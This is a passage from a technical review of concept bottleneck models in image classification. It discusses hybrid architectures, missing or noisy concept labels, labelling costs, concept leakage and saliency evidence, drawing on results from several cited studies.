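| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.066 | 0.049 |
| 2,000 | 0.055 | 0.058 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.051 | 0.010 |

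At 200 examples, the second path recovers only about a tenth of the missing signal, because so few examples can't determine 100 small weights with that much noise. Its main benefit at that size is that it does no harm. At 2,000 examples, the other two models perform about equally well, and the hybrid does much better than both. By 10,000, it is nearly the same as the standard model. These figures assume that the designer knows the right amount of shrinkage. A designer who has to choose it from 200 examples will do somewhat worse.

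A second path also makes the model harder to correct by hand. If a radiologist overwrites the model's prediction about a bone spur, the second path may still carry the network's original information about it. As Koh and colleagues point out, this means nobody can change one concept in isolation.

### Three hybrids and a dataset of shapes

Opsahl and Antun designed their three hybrids for accuracy rather than interpretability. In two of them, a layer of hidden features predicts the concepts and also connects directly to the output layer. CBM-Res adds the concept predictions and hidden features, while CBM-Skip places them side by side. The third, the Sequential Concept Model, predicts the concepts one after another at successive layers, then passes all the predictions and the last hidden layer to the output. All three train on a weighted sum of concept and label losses, as a joint bottleneck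 does.

In the bird experiments, the hybrids generally did better than the other models, even though none of the models learned the concepts properly. Two of the hybrids had about as many trainable weights as the standard network (roughly 250,000). The Sequential Concept Model had about 610,000, so its results may partly reflect its size.

A logistic regression on the true attribute labels identified every bird species correctly, so the concepts left out nothing the task needed. But when the network predicted the attributes from the pictures, it made 15 or more mistakes on half of them. Koh and colleagues put the ratio of present to absent attributes at about 1 to 9, so answering "absent" every time would produce only about 11 mistakes per picture. A complete list of concepts is therefore not enough if the network can't detect them, because it then predicts the label from an incomplete version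 of the list.

Opsahl and Antun think the failure is unsurprising because the bird labels are ambiguous and sometimes wrong. Label problems can't be the whole explanation, because Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models, which used fully retrained networks, predicted the same attributes far more accurately. The later experiment used fixed pretrained features, which probably didn't contain enough detail about wings and beaks.

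Opsahl and Antun also rounded the predicted bird concepts to yes or no before passing them on. This made the strict bottleneck substantially less accurate but hardly affected the hybrids. The hybrids seem to have relied mostly on the direct connection, which would make them similar to multitask models. The experiments did not include a multitask model, which would have been a useful comparison.

Opsahl and Antun created ConceptShapes, a family of artificial datasets, to get concepts that a network can learn. Each image contains two shapes, such as a triangle and a hexagon, in random positions. The class is the pair of shapes, and a dataset has 10, 15 or 21 classes. The concepts are other visible properties. Five describe the shapes' size, colour and stripes, and the thickness and colour of their outlines. Four optional ones describe the colours and stripes of the background.

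The concepts don't include which shapes are present, even though the shapes define the class. They help only because the generator makes them depend on the class. The user controls how strong this dependence is by choosing s, the probability that an image takes its class's typical value for each concept. At s = 1 the class fully determines the concepts, and at s = 0.5 both values of each concept are equally likely whatever the class.

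For the main experiments, Opsahl and Antun used nine concepts, s = 0.98 and between 50 and 250 images per class. They trained small networks from scratch, tuned the settings separately for each dataset size and averaged ten runs. All the concept models learned the concepts well, and the hybrids were generally the most accurate. The standard network received the same colours and stripes as input, so the hybrids had no extra information at test time. The concept labels may have helped during training by indicating which visual differences were relevant.

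Two variations changed how much information the concepts carried about the class. With five concepts instead of nine, a model that saw only the true concepts was less accurate, and the hybrids' lead over the standard network narrowed a little. With s = 0.5, the concepts carried no such information, and the hybrids did no worse than the standard network. Opsahl and Antun attribute this to the networks learning to give the concept layer little weight. A strict bottleneck using these concepts could only guess the class, apart from any leakage.

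The results on irrelevant concepts suggest that a badly chosen list need not hurt a hybrid, but the test used only five concepts, all easy to see. Learning 112 irrelevant attributes from a few hundred photographs could take up much more of a network's capacity.

### How small an omission can matter

Research on causal effects suggests that incomplete summaries can do more serious harm. In *Structural Causal Bottleneck Models*, Bing, Wahl and Runge (2026) study systems in which each variable is a long list of numbers but affects the others only through a few summaries. For example, rainfall over West Africa might depend on whether the Pacific is in an El Niño phase rather than on the temperature at every point in the ocean.

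One of Bing and colleagues' tasks is to estimate how a treatment affects an outcome when a third variable, the confounder, influences both. An analyst has to adjust for the confounder, which consists of 100 numbers. If it affects the outcome only through five summaries of those numbers, adjusting for the five is enough. They prove that this gives a more precise estimate than adjusting for all 100 numbers. The improvement was modest in their simulations, where adjusting for all 100 increased the squared error by 2 to 36 per cent.

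They then let all the confounder's numbers slightly influence the outcome, but still adjusted only for the original summaries. The summaries' advantage vanished once the variance of the added influence reached between about 2 ten-millionths and 2 hundred-thousandths of the original influence's variance. With 100 numbers, five summaries and 5,000 examples, an added influence of 2 per cent raised the error when adjusting for the summaries to 0.92, compared with 0.0002 when adjusting for all the numbers.

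Those thresholds are far smaller than the ones in the linear example, where a bottleneck trained on 5,000 examples can miss a signal of about 0.02 before it falls behind. This is probably because the summaries reduced error only slightly to begin with, so a small bias could cancel the gain, and because the simulated outcomes had very little noise. When Bing and colleagues raised the noise variance from 0.0001 to 1, the tolerable omission grew in proportion, from 3 billionths to 3 hundred-thousandths. It also shrank as the sample grew. Both changes match the crossover formula above, in which the largest tolerable δ is about dσ_Y²/(n − d − 1). The thresholds for predicting grades from X-rays would be different, but they would depend on noise and sample size in the same way.

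Bing and colleagues also found that when they learned summaries from data without knowing the right number, learning too many was safer, because they lost information only when they had too few. A set that contains all the necessary summaries along with others still allows a valid adjustment, though a somewhat less precise one.

Learning the summaries can also leave out information, because a slightly wrong summary misses part of what the true one contains. In the confounder task with 1,000 examples, adjusting for the true summaries gave about 15 per cent less error than adjusting for everything. When Bing and colleagues learned the summaries from the same examples, the average error was about 15 times as high as with full adjustment. With 100,000 examples, the learned summaries were nearly as good as the true ones. The summaries in these simulations had no labels. Concept labels should make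 them easier to learn, but a concept model trained on few images could still learn them slightly wrong and lose information in the same way.

### A benchmark with a gap in the concepts

Real datasets rarely allow a clean test of what happens when a concept is left out, because nobody knows everything the label depends on. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by generating data from a known rule. Its benchmark lets users vary which concepts a model receives.

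In one task, models sort cartoon robots into two types, Glorps and Drents. The type depends on body parts such as the head, mouth and antennae, but most of all on whether the feet are pointy. The feet come in ten designs, five pointy and five flat, but the training images show only six. Skirzyński and colleagues compared two lists of concepts. The first has seven, including whether the feet are pointy. The second replaces that concept with six, one for each foot design in the training images, as an annotator who had seen only those images might do.

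During training, the second list loses no information about whether the feet are pointy, because each of the six designs is either pointy or flat. At test time, 40 per cent of the robots have one of the other four designs. All six foot concepts are false for these robots, so a strict bottleneck has no information about whether their feet are pointy. More training images with the same six designs would not reveal the problem.

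The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs. The "corrected" columns show accuracy after the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with their true values for the robots where this seemed likely to change the answer. The standard network scored 88 per cent.

| Model | Pointy-feet concept | Six foot designs | Pointy-feet concept, corrected | Six foot designs, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
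| Strict bottleneck | 84.5 | 77.6 | 92.0 | 85.7 |
| CEM | 84.2 | 85.8 | 89.2 | 87.6 |
| ProbCBM | 86.8 | 86.1 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| ECBM | 87.3 | 74.0 | 91.0 | 84.3 |

The last three models can use information from the image beyond the listed concepts. CEM represents each concept as a learned list of numbers, ProbCBM adds uncertainty to this kind of representation, and ECBM learns both to detect concepts and to predict the label from one shared encoding of the image.

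Before corrections, the strict bottleneck lost 7 points when the pointy-feet concept was missing, while CEM and ProbCBM lost little or nothing. Skirzyński and colleagues still conclude that no architecture can make up for a missing concept, because none of the four beat the standard network even after correction. Both readings are fair, since the extra information in CEM and ProbCBM prevented most of the loss but didn't give them the advantage that a better list of concepts would have.

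Follow-up tests on four runs suggest why extra capacity doesn't fully solve the problem. A new classifier trained on CEM's internal numbers could recover the shape of the unfamiliar feet with 99 per cent accuracy. But CEM itself had learned to recognise foot shape only from familiar designs, so it made little use of that information. ECBM had a different problem. Its accuracy rose by 8 points when the researchers retrained it without the concept losses. Learning an incomplete list of concepts had made the shared encoding worse for predicting the label, and a second path that draws on this encoding can't recover information that the concept loss has removed from it.

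The benchmark does not test whether concepts reduce the amount of training data needed, because each task has only one training size. With 3,800 training robots, every concept model performed slightly worse than the standard network before corrections, even when it used the better concept list.

A second task, checking whether Sudoku boards are valid, used only 600 training boards. The 27 concepts are whether each row, column and block contains every digit once, so they are complete by definition. Skirzyński and colleagues let the models decline to answer and set a target of 99 per cent accuracy on the answers the models did give. On clearly legible boards, the strict bottleneck gave answers for 80 per cent and the standard network for under 3 per cent.

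This is a large gap on a small training set, but the concept labels may not explain all of it. The bottleneck's architecture grouped the cells into rows, columns and blocks in advance, while the standard network had to learn those groups. The generator lets users choose the number of boards, and each model trains in minutes, so a learning curve with equally structured networks would be quick to produce.

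## What do concept labels cost, and what if they are few or wrong?

In the last section, the program that drew each robot or Sudoku board also wrote its concept labels, so the labels took no human work and had no errors. For X-rays, a person has to supply every label and can make mistakes. With ten concepts, 1,000 X-rays need 10,000 concept labels in addition to 1,000 grades.

### The price at which concept labels pay for themselves

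Suppose the fourfold saving on knee X-rays also holds for a smaller project, so that 1,000 X-rays with concept labels do the work of 4,000 without. If one X-ray again costs m to obtain and grade, and one concept label costs p, the two projects cost

- with concepts: 1,000m + 10,000p
- without concepts: 4,000m

Concept labels are cheaper when p is below 0.3m. In general, if k concepts reduce the number of images needed by a factor of r, concept labels are cheaper when p is below (r − 1)m/k.

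| Case | r | k | Highest worthwhile price per concept label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee result, ten signs | 4 | 10 | 0.30m |
| Knee result, all 18 recorded signs | 4 | 18 | 0.17m |
| Half the knee ratio, ten signs | 2 | 10 | 0.10m |
| Knee ratio, but with the 312 bird attributes | 4 | 312 | 0.01m |

The table has a row for 18 signs because the radiologists recorded eight that Koh and colleagues later dropped. A hospital that doesn't know in advance which signs will be useful has to pay for all of them.

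Koh and colleagues' argument that p is low and m is high in medicine is strongest when a doctor records the signs and the grade in the same reading. If a hospital already has an archive of graded X-rays, m is close to zero, and someone has to reopen every image to add the signs. If the archive has no grades and a radiologist needs a minute to grade an X-ray, she would have to score each sign in under 18 seconds. That seems feasible for signs she checks anyway, but less so for others.

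The argument also depends on fewer X-rays meaning fewer patients, but the random quarter of the knee X-rays probably still covered more than 90% of the training patients. Putting ten labels on each of those 5,335 X-rays takes 53,350 labels and would have avoided recruiting about 200 people, or one person for every 260 labels. If recruitment is the main expense, the knee result is weak evidence that concept labels save money.

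### Labelling only some of the images

Labeling the concepts in only some of the images costs less. If a tenth of the X-rays had concept labels and the fourfold saving remained, the limit on p would rise from 0.3m to 3m. Nobody seems to have tested whether the saving would remain. The studies below keep all the images and final labels, and vary only the share of images with concept labels.

*Less Annotation, More Interpretation* does this for breast and lung cancer, with between 1,204 and 1,545 training images per task. To make up for missing labels, its model uses knowledge of how often each concept occurs in benign and malignant cases. For unlabelled malignant nodules, for example, a loss term pushes the average predicted frequency of spiky edges towards the known frequency. The same knowledge sets the starting weights of the final layer. If 80 per cent of nodules with spiky edges and 30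 per cent of other nodules are malignant, the weight on spiky edges starts at ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.3/0.7), or about 2.2.

The table compares this model with an ordinary bottleneck. Concept AUC is the AUROC for detecting each concept, averaged over the concepts. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Images | Concept AUC with 10% of patients labelled | Diagnosis AUC, averaged over 0–20% labelled |
|---|---|---|
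| Breast masses | 0.619 → 0.741 | 0.819 → 0.825 |
| Breast calcifications | 0.650 → 0.787 | 0.763 → 0.758 |
| Lung nodules | 0.597 → 0.642 | 0.672 → 0.773 |

The new model recognised the concepts better in all three tasks, but its diagnoses were clearly better only for lung nodules. On that task, the ordinary bottleneck had done worse than a network without concepts, and the new model roughly matched that network. On the breast images, the ordinary bottleneck diagnosed just as well while barely recognising the concepts, so its concept values must have carried other information about the diagnosis, which is called concept leakage.

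In a further test, replacing wrong concept predictions with the true values raised the diagnosis AUC for nodules from 0.764 to 0.903 when 10 per cent of patients were labelled, but for breast masses only from 0.825 to 0.836. More concept labels could therefore help a lot with nodules but very little with masses.

Most of the gain in concept AUC came from the starting weights. With random starting weights, the average for masses over the same 0–20 per cent range fell from 0.716 to 0.653, while dropping the frequency loss made almost no difference. The 10 per cent figure somewhat overstates the method's performance, because the frequencies came from the concept labels of all the training patients. With frequencies based on general radiological knowledge instead, the average for masses was 0.681, still well above the ordinary bottleneck's 0.585.

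Other methods estimate the missing labels. In *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) average the concept labels of the labelled images most similar to an unlabelled one, giving closer matches more weight. If three matches lie at distances of 1, 2 and 4, their weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If only the nearest and the farthest show a bone spur, the estimated label for bone spur is 5/7, or about 0.71.

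With concept labels on 10 per cent of the images, average accuracy across four datasets was 2.44 per cent lower for concepts and 3.93 per cent lower for the final label than with the best fully labelled model. But guessing the missing labels depends on a good measure of resemblance between images. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model*, argue that features pretrained on everyday photographs are poorly suited to clinical images, and instead compare ultrasound scans using features adapted to the task.

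### What the extra concept labels buy

Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, give the clearest comparison of few and many concept labels. They train their bottleneck with class labels for every image, and vary the share of images that also have concept labels and outlines of the relevant regions from 5 to 100 per cent. They score concepts by mean average precision, which is high when a model ranks images that show a concept above images that don't.

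| Dataset | Images with concept labels at 5% | Class accuracy, 5% → 100% | Concept precision, 5% → 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments | 53 | 91.9 → 93.5 | 47.2 → 81.5 |
| Birds | 200 | 84.9 → 85.9 | 23.0 → 32.0 |
| Objects and their parts | 619 | 88.6 → 88.3 | 78.8 → 88.5 |
| Faces | 1,187 | 41.9 → 41.2 | 63.4 → 73.2 |

Using twenty times as many concept labels made the model's concept predictions much more accurate but hardly changed its class accuracy. The classifier evidently learned mostly from the class labels. It is unclear whether even the first 5 per cent of concept labels helped it, because Yan and colleagues report no run without them.

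Their fully labelled model beat a linear probe on the same pretrained network by 1.5 to 15.9 points on six datasets, but they also retrained the network's last block. With that block frozen, the model scored lower than the probe on monuments (87.2 against 88.2 per cent) and birds (75.5 against 84.4 per cent), so retraining probably explains much of the lead.

The outlines had a clearer benefit. With annotations on 5 per cent of images, the model's strongest evidence for a concept fell in or near the right region 68 to nearly 100 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 13 to 62 per cent without the outlines. For checking which parts of an image the model uses, a few outlines may help more than many additional concept labels.

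A shortage of concept labels does more harm when the second stage needs several concepts to be right at once. In *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026) trained a network to describe the objects in computer-drawn scenes, then gave the descriptions to a program that searches for a logical rule. One per cent of the 70,000 training images is still 700 labelled scenes.

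| Scenes with concept labels | Shape | Colour | Size | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71.4 | 21.8 | 88.1 | 83.6 |
| 5% | 80.8 | 44.5 | 96.1 | 90.4 |
| 25% | 84.1 | 82.1 | 97.5 | 93.9 |
| 100% | 93.1 | 91.4 | 98.8 | 96.8 |

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that structural properties need fewer labels than surface ones, but the network also learned material, a surface property, quickly. The number of values a property can take may matter more, since these scenes have two sizes and two materials but eight colours.

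With 1 per cent of the labels, the program could find the rule "contains a yellow sphere". It needed 25 per cent to find "a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere", and 75 per cent to find "a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube". The two-sphere rule depends on six properties. If the network's mistakes are independent, it gets all six right in about 2 per cent of cases with 1 per cent of the labels, and about 45 per cent of cases with 25 per cent of the labels.

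### How wrong labels do harm

Wrong concept labels affect the two parts of a bottleneck differently. The function g, from image to concepts, is trained to predict the labels, so random mistakes make it less precise but average out as the number of images grows. In independent training, the function f, from concepts to the final label, takes the same labels as inputs. Mistakes in these inputs bias f's weights, and more data does not remove the bias. Statisticians call this the errors-in-variables problem.

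Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar discuss the case of a single noisy concept. If the true concept has variance σ² and the mistakes have variance σ_u², least squares multiplies the concept's weight by

σ² / (σ² + σ_u²).

With σ² = 1 and σ_u² = 0.5, a true weight of 1 shrinks to 0.67. The noise biases the weights of the other concepts only when the noisy concept is correlated with them, and the noisy concept's own weight then shrinks further than the formula predicts. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar omit this condition when they say that the noise biases all the other weights.

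Suppose a grade depends on bone spurs and joint space narrowing, each with variance 1 and a true weight of 1, and only the spur scores contain mistakes.

| Correlation between the two signs | Weight on spurs | Weight on narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 1.47 |

At a correlation of 0.8, narrowing appears to matter more than three times as much as spurs. These weights are still the best for scores that contain the same mistakes, but they suit g's predictions badly because those have different errors. Sequential training avoids this mismatch because g has averaged out many of the annotators' mistakes before f is fitted.

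The earlier linear example, with 100 inputs and five concepts, shows the size of this difference. The table gives excess errors when the mistakes in every concept label have variance 0.5, which is about 31 per cent of the variation in the recorded concepts. The figures for sequential training are approximate.

| Training examples | Standard | Independent, correct labels | Independent, noisy labels | Sequential, noisy labels |
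|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.111 | 0.127 | 0.419 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.122 | 0.016 | 0.134 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.0015 | 0.101 | 0.007 |

At 200 examples, the noise more than triples the bottleneck's error, to about 0.43, which matches the error of a standard model with the best shrinkage. With independent training, the bottleneck's error cannot fall below about 0.098, and the standard model becomes more accurate at around 900 examples. Sequential training has no such limit, and its error stays below the standard model's.

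### Noisy labels on birds and other animals

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, corrupted 10 to 40 per cent of the labels in the bird dataset. They flipped concept labels between present and absent, and replaced species labels with other species chosen at random. With clean labels, their independent bottleneck identified 74.3 per cent of birds correctly. The table shows species accuracy, in per cent, after corruption.

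| Labels corrupted | Independent | Sequential | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.7 | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| 20% | 50.3 | 59.3 | 69.2 |
| 30% | 23.3 | 47.0 | 59.8 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 6.1 | 50.1 |

Sequential training did better than independent training at every noise level, as the errors-in-variables argument predicts. Joint training did best, because it can adjust the concept values to suit the species labels. It paid for this in meaning, since its concept accuracy at 40 per cent noise was only 57.3 per cent, against 85.4 for the other two. (Even 85.4 is poor, since always answering "absent" would score about 90.)

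To isolate the damage to f, Park and colleagues also gave the independent bottleneck the true value of every concept at test time, so mistakes by g no longer mattered. Accuracy was 99.8 per cent for the model trained on clean labels, 95.7 per cent with 20 per cent noise and 53.1 per cent with 40 per cent noise. At the highest noise level, f had therefore learned badly distorted weights.

Corrupting only the concept labels did almost as much damage as corrupting both the concept and species labels, while corrupting only the species labels did much less. Park and colleagues attribute this to the simple linear layer that predicts the species, which can't easily overfit wrong labels. The number of possible answers probably matters too. When 40 per cent of species labels are wrong, the errors are spread over 199 other species, so the right label is still by far the most common. A yes-or-no concept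 has only one wrong answer, so the same error rate leaves 60 per cent of labels with the right answer and 40 per cent with the same wrong one.

That narrow majority is harder to detect in a small sample. Suppose a vote over a species' pictures decides whether it has an attribute, and 20 per cent of the labels are wrong. With 25 pictures, the vote is right 99.96 per cent of the time. With five, it is right 94 per cent of the time, which means six or seven mistakes among 112 attributes. Wrong labels should therefore do the most harm when training data are scarce, which is also when concept labels are expected to help most.

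Park and colleagues did not vary the number of images, but their second dataset fits this prediction. It contains about 750 pictures of each of 50 animals, compared with 59 per bird species (including test pictures). With 20 per cent noise, the independent bottleneck lost 4 points on this dataset, compared with 24 on birds.

Another training method looks for weights whose loss barely rises when the weights change slightly. It raised the independent bottleneck's accuracy on birds by 3.9 points with 20 per cent label noise, but by 4.7 points with clean labels, so it seems to be a general improvement more than a fix for label noise.

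Labels that take less work to collect can be noisy in a different way. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT which of the 112 attributes each bird species has. This takes only 22,400 answers, whereas the original crowdworkers gave about 3.7 million. A bottleneck trained on ChatGPT's answers identified 68.5 per cent of birds, 5.8 percentage points fewer than one trained on the usual labels. They report that ChatGPT's answers matched the human labels only 21.8 per cent of the time. This figure probably counts only attributes marked as present, since a list that marked everything absent would match most of the human labels.

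### Mistakes and real differences

Concept labels vary both because cases really differ and because annotators make mistakes. In the linear example, the variance σ_C² describes real differences in bone spurs between knees that look alike on an X-ray, and these differences affect the grade. An annotator's mistake changes only the recorded score, so it provides no information about the grade unless the same reader assigned both and the mistake also influenced the grade.

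Labeling mistakes and real differences need to be handled differently. Having several people label each image averages out the mistakes and keeps the real differences, but the majority vote on the bird data removes both.

Researchers can estimate how much of the variation is error by having two people label the same images. If their mistakes are independent and equally large, the correlation between their scores estimates σ²/(σ² + σ_u²), the factor by which the weight shrinks. The noise in the linear example would give a correlation of 0.69. In the knee data, only one radiologist assessed the bone spurs and hardened bone, so researchers cannot make this estimate for them.

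Even a correct label can be impossible to learn from the image. Some of the knee scores have decimals, such as 1.2 or 1.4, which record how a sign has progressed since earlier visits. A single X-ray doesn't show that history, so Koh and colleagues dropped the decimal part of the scores.

### Rare concepts

The eight signs that Koh and colleagues dropped were absent from at least 95 per cent of the training X-rays. These signs describe cysts, calcium deposits in the cartilage and attrition (the wearing away of bone). Koh and colleagues found too few positive examples to predict the signs accurately, and including the signs made the grades less accurate, though they do not report by how much.

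If at most 5% of X-rays show a cyst, a set of 21,340 has up to 1,067 positive examples, but a hospital with 500 X-rays would have at most 25, perhaps from only a few patients. The model would have to learn from these what a cyst looks like, and f would have to learn what a cyst implies about the grade.

The way the losses are scaled may make this problem worse. Koh and colleagues rescaled each sign they kept to have a variance of 1. If they had done the same for a yes-or-no sign present in 2 per cent of X-rays, each positive case would lie seven standard deviations above the average. Predicting the average for such a case would add 49 to the squared error, compared with 1 for a sign present in half of the X-rays. A few unusual knees could then strongly influence the shared features.

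Rare concepts are also the most vulnerable to wrong labels. The rarest attributes in the bird set belong to ten of the 200 species, or 5 per cent. If annotators flip 20 per cent of the labels, they mark such an attribute as present correctly in 4 per cent of pictures and wrongly in 19 per cent, so only about one "present" label in six is right. For an attribute that half the species have, four in five would be right.

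Dropping a rare concept also loses information. Of the 18 signs, attrition is probably the closest to bone deformity, which none of the ten remaining concepts covers. Short lists of concepts suit small samples, so a hospital with 500 X-rays should probably leave attrition out, while one with 50,000 might do better to keep it.

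## Is it the meaning of the concepts that helps?

Human-defined concepts may help for reasons unrelated to their meaning. Perhaps any extra target would improve a network's features, any layer of ten numbers would discourage overfitting, and any added text would steer a model built on CLIP. If so, a hospital that pays a radiologist to score bone spurs would do as well with random labels, which are free.

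A bone-spur score is informative because it varies with the grade and with something visible in the X-ray. It is also meaningful because doctors have a name for what it records. A label can have one property without the other. The day of the week a patient came in is meaningful but unrelated to the condition of the knee, while ten numbers from a middle layer of a well-trained network are informative, but nobody has a name for what they record.

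### Controls that could decide it

| Control | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the concept labels among the images | Any extra target helps |
| Replace the concepts with random words or random directions | Any text, or any set of scores, helps |
| Keep the narrow layer but drop the concept loss | A narrow layer helps by itself |
| Tune every model with equal effort | The concept model was only better tuned |

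Koh and colleagues controlled for the narrow layer, as their standard model had a layer of the same width as the bottleneck. A narrow layer alone can't explain why the concept model needed less training data on knee X-rays. Opsahl and Antun came closest to tuning the models equally, giving each the same number of search trials. The brain tumour study has the fullest set of small-sample scores, but its learning curves include none of these controls.

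*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) found that flipping some of the concept labels at random, a milder version of shuffling them, generally lowers accuracy on the final task, as it did on birds in the last section. Opsahl and Antun used few images in their tests on artificial shapes. When the concepts were unrelated to the class, they report only that their hybrids did no worse than the standard network. If any extra target helped, the hybrids should have kept their lead.

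Both tests remove information from the labels, so they can't separate the effect of information from the effect of meaning. A better test would swap whole attribute lists between bird species, giving the pelican's 112 labels to the sparrow and so on. The lists would identify the species as well as before, but the species labeled "webbed feet" would no longer have that trait in common. None of the studies of annotated concepts discussed here did this.

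### How a concept score can carry the grade

Concept leakage makes the question harder, because a predicted concept value can contain more than the concept. Suppose that grades 0 to 3 are equally common, and that bone spurs are present in every knee of grade 2 or 3 and in no others. A jointly trained model might learn these scores:

| Grade | True spur label | Predicted spur score |
|---|---|---|
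| 0 | absent (0) | 0.1 |
| 1 | absent (0) | 0.3 |
| 2 | present (1) | 0.7 |
| 3 | present (1) | 0.9 |

Every score is correct when rounded to yes or no, but the exact score also reveals the grade, which the true spur label can't do.

Training on the joint loss encourages this. If both losses are cross-entropies (the usual loss for classification), the imperfect scores give a concept loss of 0.23, compared with zero for perfect ones. If the scores conveyed only whether a spur was present, the model would have to split its prediction evenly between two grades, giving a label loss of ln 2, or 0.69. The leaked information can bring the label loss close to zero. Leaking therefore lowers the total loss even with λ = 1, and at the λ of 0.01 that Koh and colleagues used for birds, the imperfect scores add almost nothing to the total.

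*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) shows the effect on artificial data whose concept labels contain no information about the class. A bottleneck with continuous scores still classified accurately. Rounding the scores reduced accuracy to about 0.5, no better than guessing.

The joint knee models that Margeloiu and colleagues trained on a single concept leaked in the same way. Sequential training fits g without using the grades, so it does not reward g for adding information about them. Even so, the sequential model did slightly better than the radiologists' true score on nine of the ten concepts. A likely reason is that a continuous prediction also reflects how pronounced or doubtful a sign is, and this varies with the grade.

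*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes leakage to the concept loss. This loss requires that a concept can be recovered from its assigned number, but it doesn't prevent the number from carrying other information. In the extreme case, the number could encode the whole image.

To measure leakage, they left some known properties out of the concept list and trained small classifiers to predict each one, either from the true concepts alone or from the concepts and the model's internal numbers together. Leakage is the share of the uncertainty about the property that adding the internal numbers removes. They also built a stricter bottleneck that penalizes any part of an internal number that its concept can't predict.

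| Dataset | Leakage, standard model (%) | Leakage, bottleneck (%) | Task accuracy, bottleneck (%) | Task accuracy, strictest penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on a robot arm | 35.0 | 28.1 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Coloured 3D shapes | 45.5 | 18.1 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8 | 18.5 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 | 3.8 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| Animals | 1.5 | 1.4 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

On the first two datasets, the task was to name an object's shape from concepts that carry little information about it. The ordinary bottleneck was still almost perfect, so nearly all of its accuracy came from leakage. On the bird and animal datasets, accuracy fell by only 2 to 4 points under the strictest penalty. Measured leakage was also low there for the standard model, probably because most of the omitted attributes can be inferred from the listed ones.

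A little leakage can be enough to keep accuracy high. With a mild penalty, leakage on the coloured shapes fell to 2.5 per cent, but accuracy stayed at 100 per cent.

### What leakage means for small samples

In the linear analysis, the bottleneck had an advantage because noise in the label could affect only the few weights that connect concepts to the label. This is true only if g learns from the concept labels alone. In joint training, the error on the label also changes g, so g can fit noise in the grades and pass it on through the scores. With enough leakage, the model is a standard model with an extra loss, much like the multitask model, and any gain must come from better features or easier training.

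Leakage can also supply information that an incomplete concept list leaves out. A leaky bottleneck is therefore in effect an unplanned hybrid model, with concept scores that also carry the hidden information a deliberate hybrid would send through a separate path.

How far this undermines the evidence depends on the training scheme. The fourfold saving on knee X-rays came from a sequential bottleneck, where the restriction mostly holds. But the restriction is a poor explanation for the slight lead on small sets of bird pictures, which came from a joint bottleneck. Neither Margeloiu and colleagues nor Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage at different training-set sizes. Leakage could be weaker on small samples, since a model has to learn what to leak from the same few labels.

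### Do the labels direct the network to the right place?

If a bone-spur label helps because of what it describes, it should make the network rely more on the edge of the joint. Researchers can check this with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction.

Margeloiu and colleagues made such maps for bottlenecks trained on images of birds. The maps for wing pattern covered the entire bird, and those for leg colour missed the legs. Bottlenecks trained independently had the same problem as those trained jointly, so leakage from the species labels can't be the whole cause. Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that the maps may also be inaccurate.

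*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* illustrates a related failure with a picture of a hummingbird. When the researchers masked the parts of the bird that the concepts describe, the scores for several of those concepts rose. Two of the four concepts shown were wrong, yet the model still named the species correctly. This is only one picture, but it is consistent with a network that recognises the species from the rest of the image and then predicts the concepts that go with it.

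Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, suspected that the bird data were to blame, because every picture of a species has the same concept labels. They made artificial images of three playing cards, with the type of poker hand as the class and the individual cards as the concepts. In two versions of the dataset, each image had its own labels for all 52 cards. In a third, every hand of a given type contained the same three cards, so the concept labels were fixed for each class, as in the bird data.

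For each concept, the researchers measured how much of the positive relevance on the three cards fell on the matching card. With per-image labels, the share was about 70 to 80 per cent for most concepts. In a network with the same architecture but no concept loss, it was only 30 to 40 per cent, about what an even spread would produce. So the concept labels directed the network to the right place, although nobody had marked where the cards were.

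When labels were fixed per class, most concept predictions relied on the wrong cards. For example, the two and the four of hearts always appeared together, so the network could not learn from the training set which was which. The network correctly located the four of clubs, which appeared in two types of hand with different other cards.

This supports the explanation that concept labels help a network select relevant features, and it suggests why a network might learn more from ten scores per knee than from one list per species. But each version had about 7,000 training images, and Furby and colleagues compared which parts of the images the models used, not how many images they needed for training.

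On real chest X-rays the result was weaker. When each image had its own concept labels, the maps differed between concepts and often fell inside the regions that radiologists had outlined, but even for the best concepts, less than 40 per cent of the relevance was there. When all images in a class shared the same concept labels, the maps looked much the same for every concept. The models with class-level labels also had far fewer images, between 636 and 44,974 compared with 223,414, which may account for some of the difference.

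For annotated concepts, the controls rule out the narrow layer as the source of the knee result and suggest that the labels must carry relevant information. They don't show that the information has to be meaningful to people. One could test this by replacing the radiologist's ten scores with ten unnamed numbers from a network trained on all the X-rays. If these reduced the number of training images needed by as much, the concepts' meaning would not matter for learning. Meaningful concepts would still be useful to the hospital, because a doctor can score a bone spur without first collecting 21,340 X-rays.

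### Random directions in place of generated concepts

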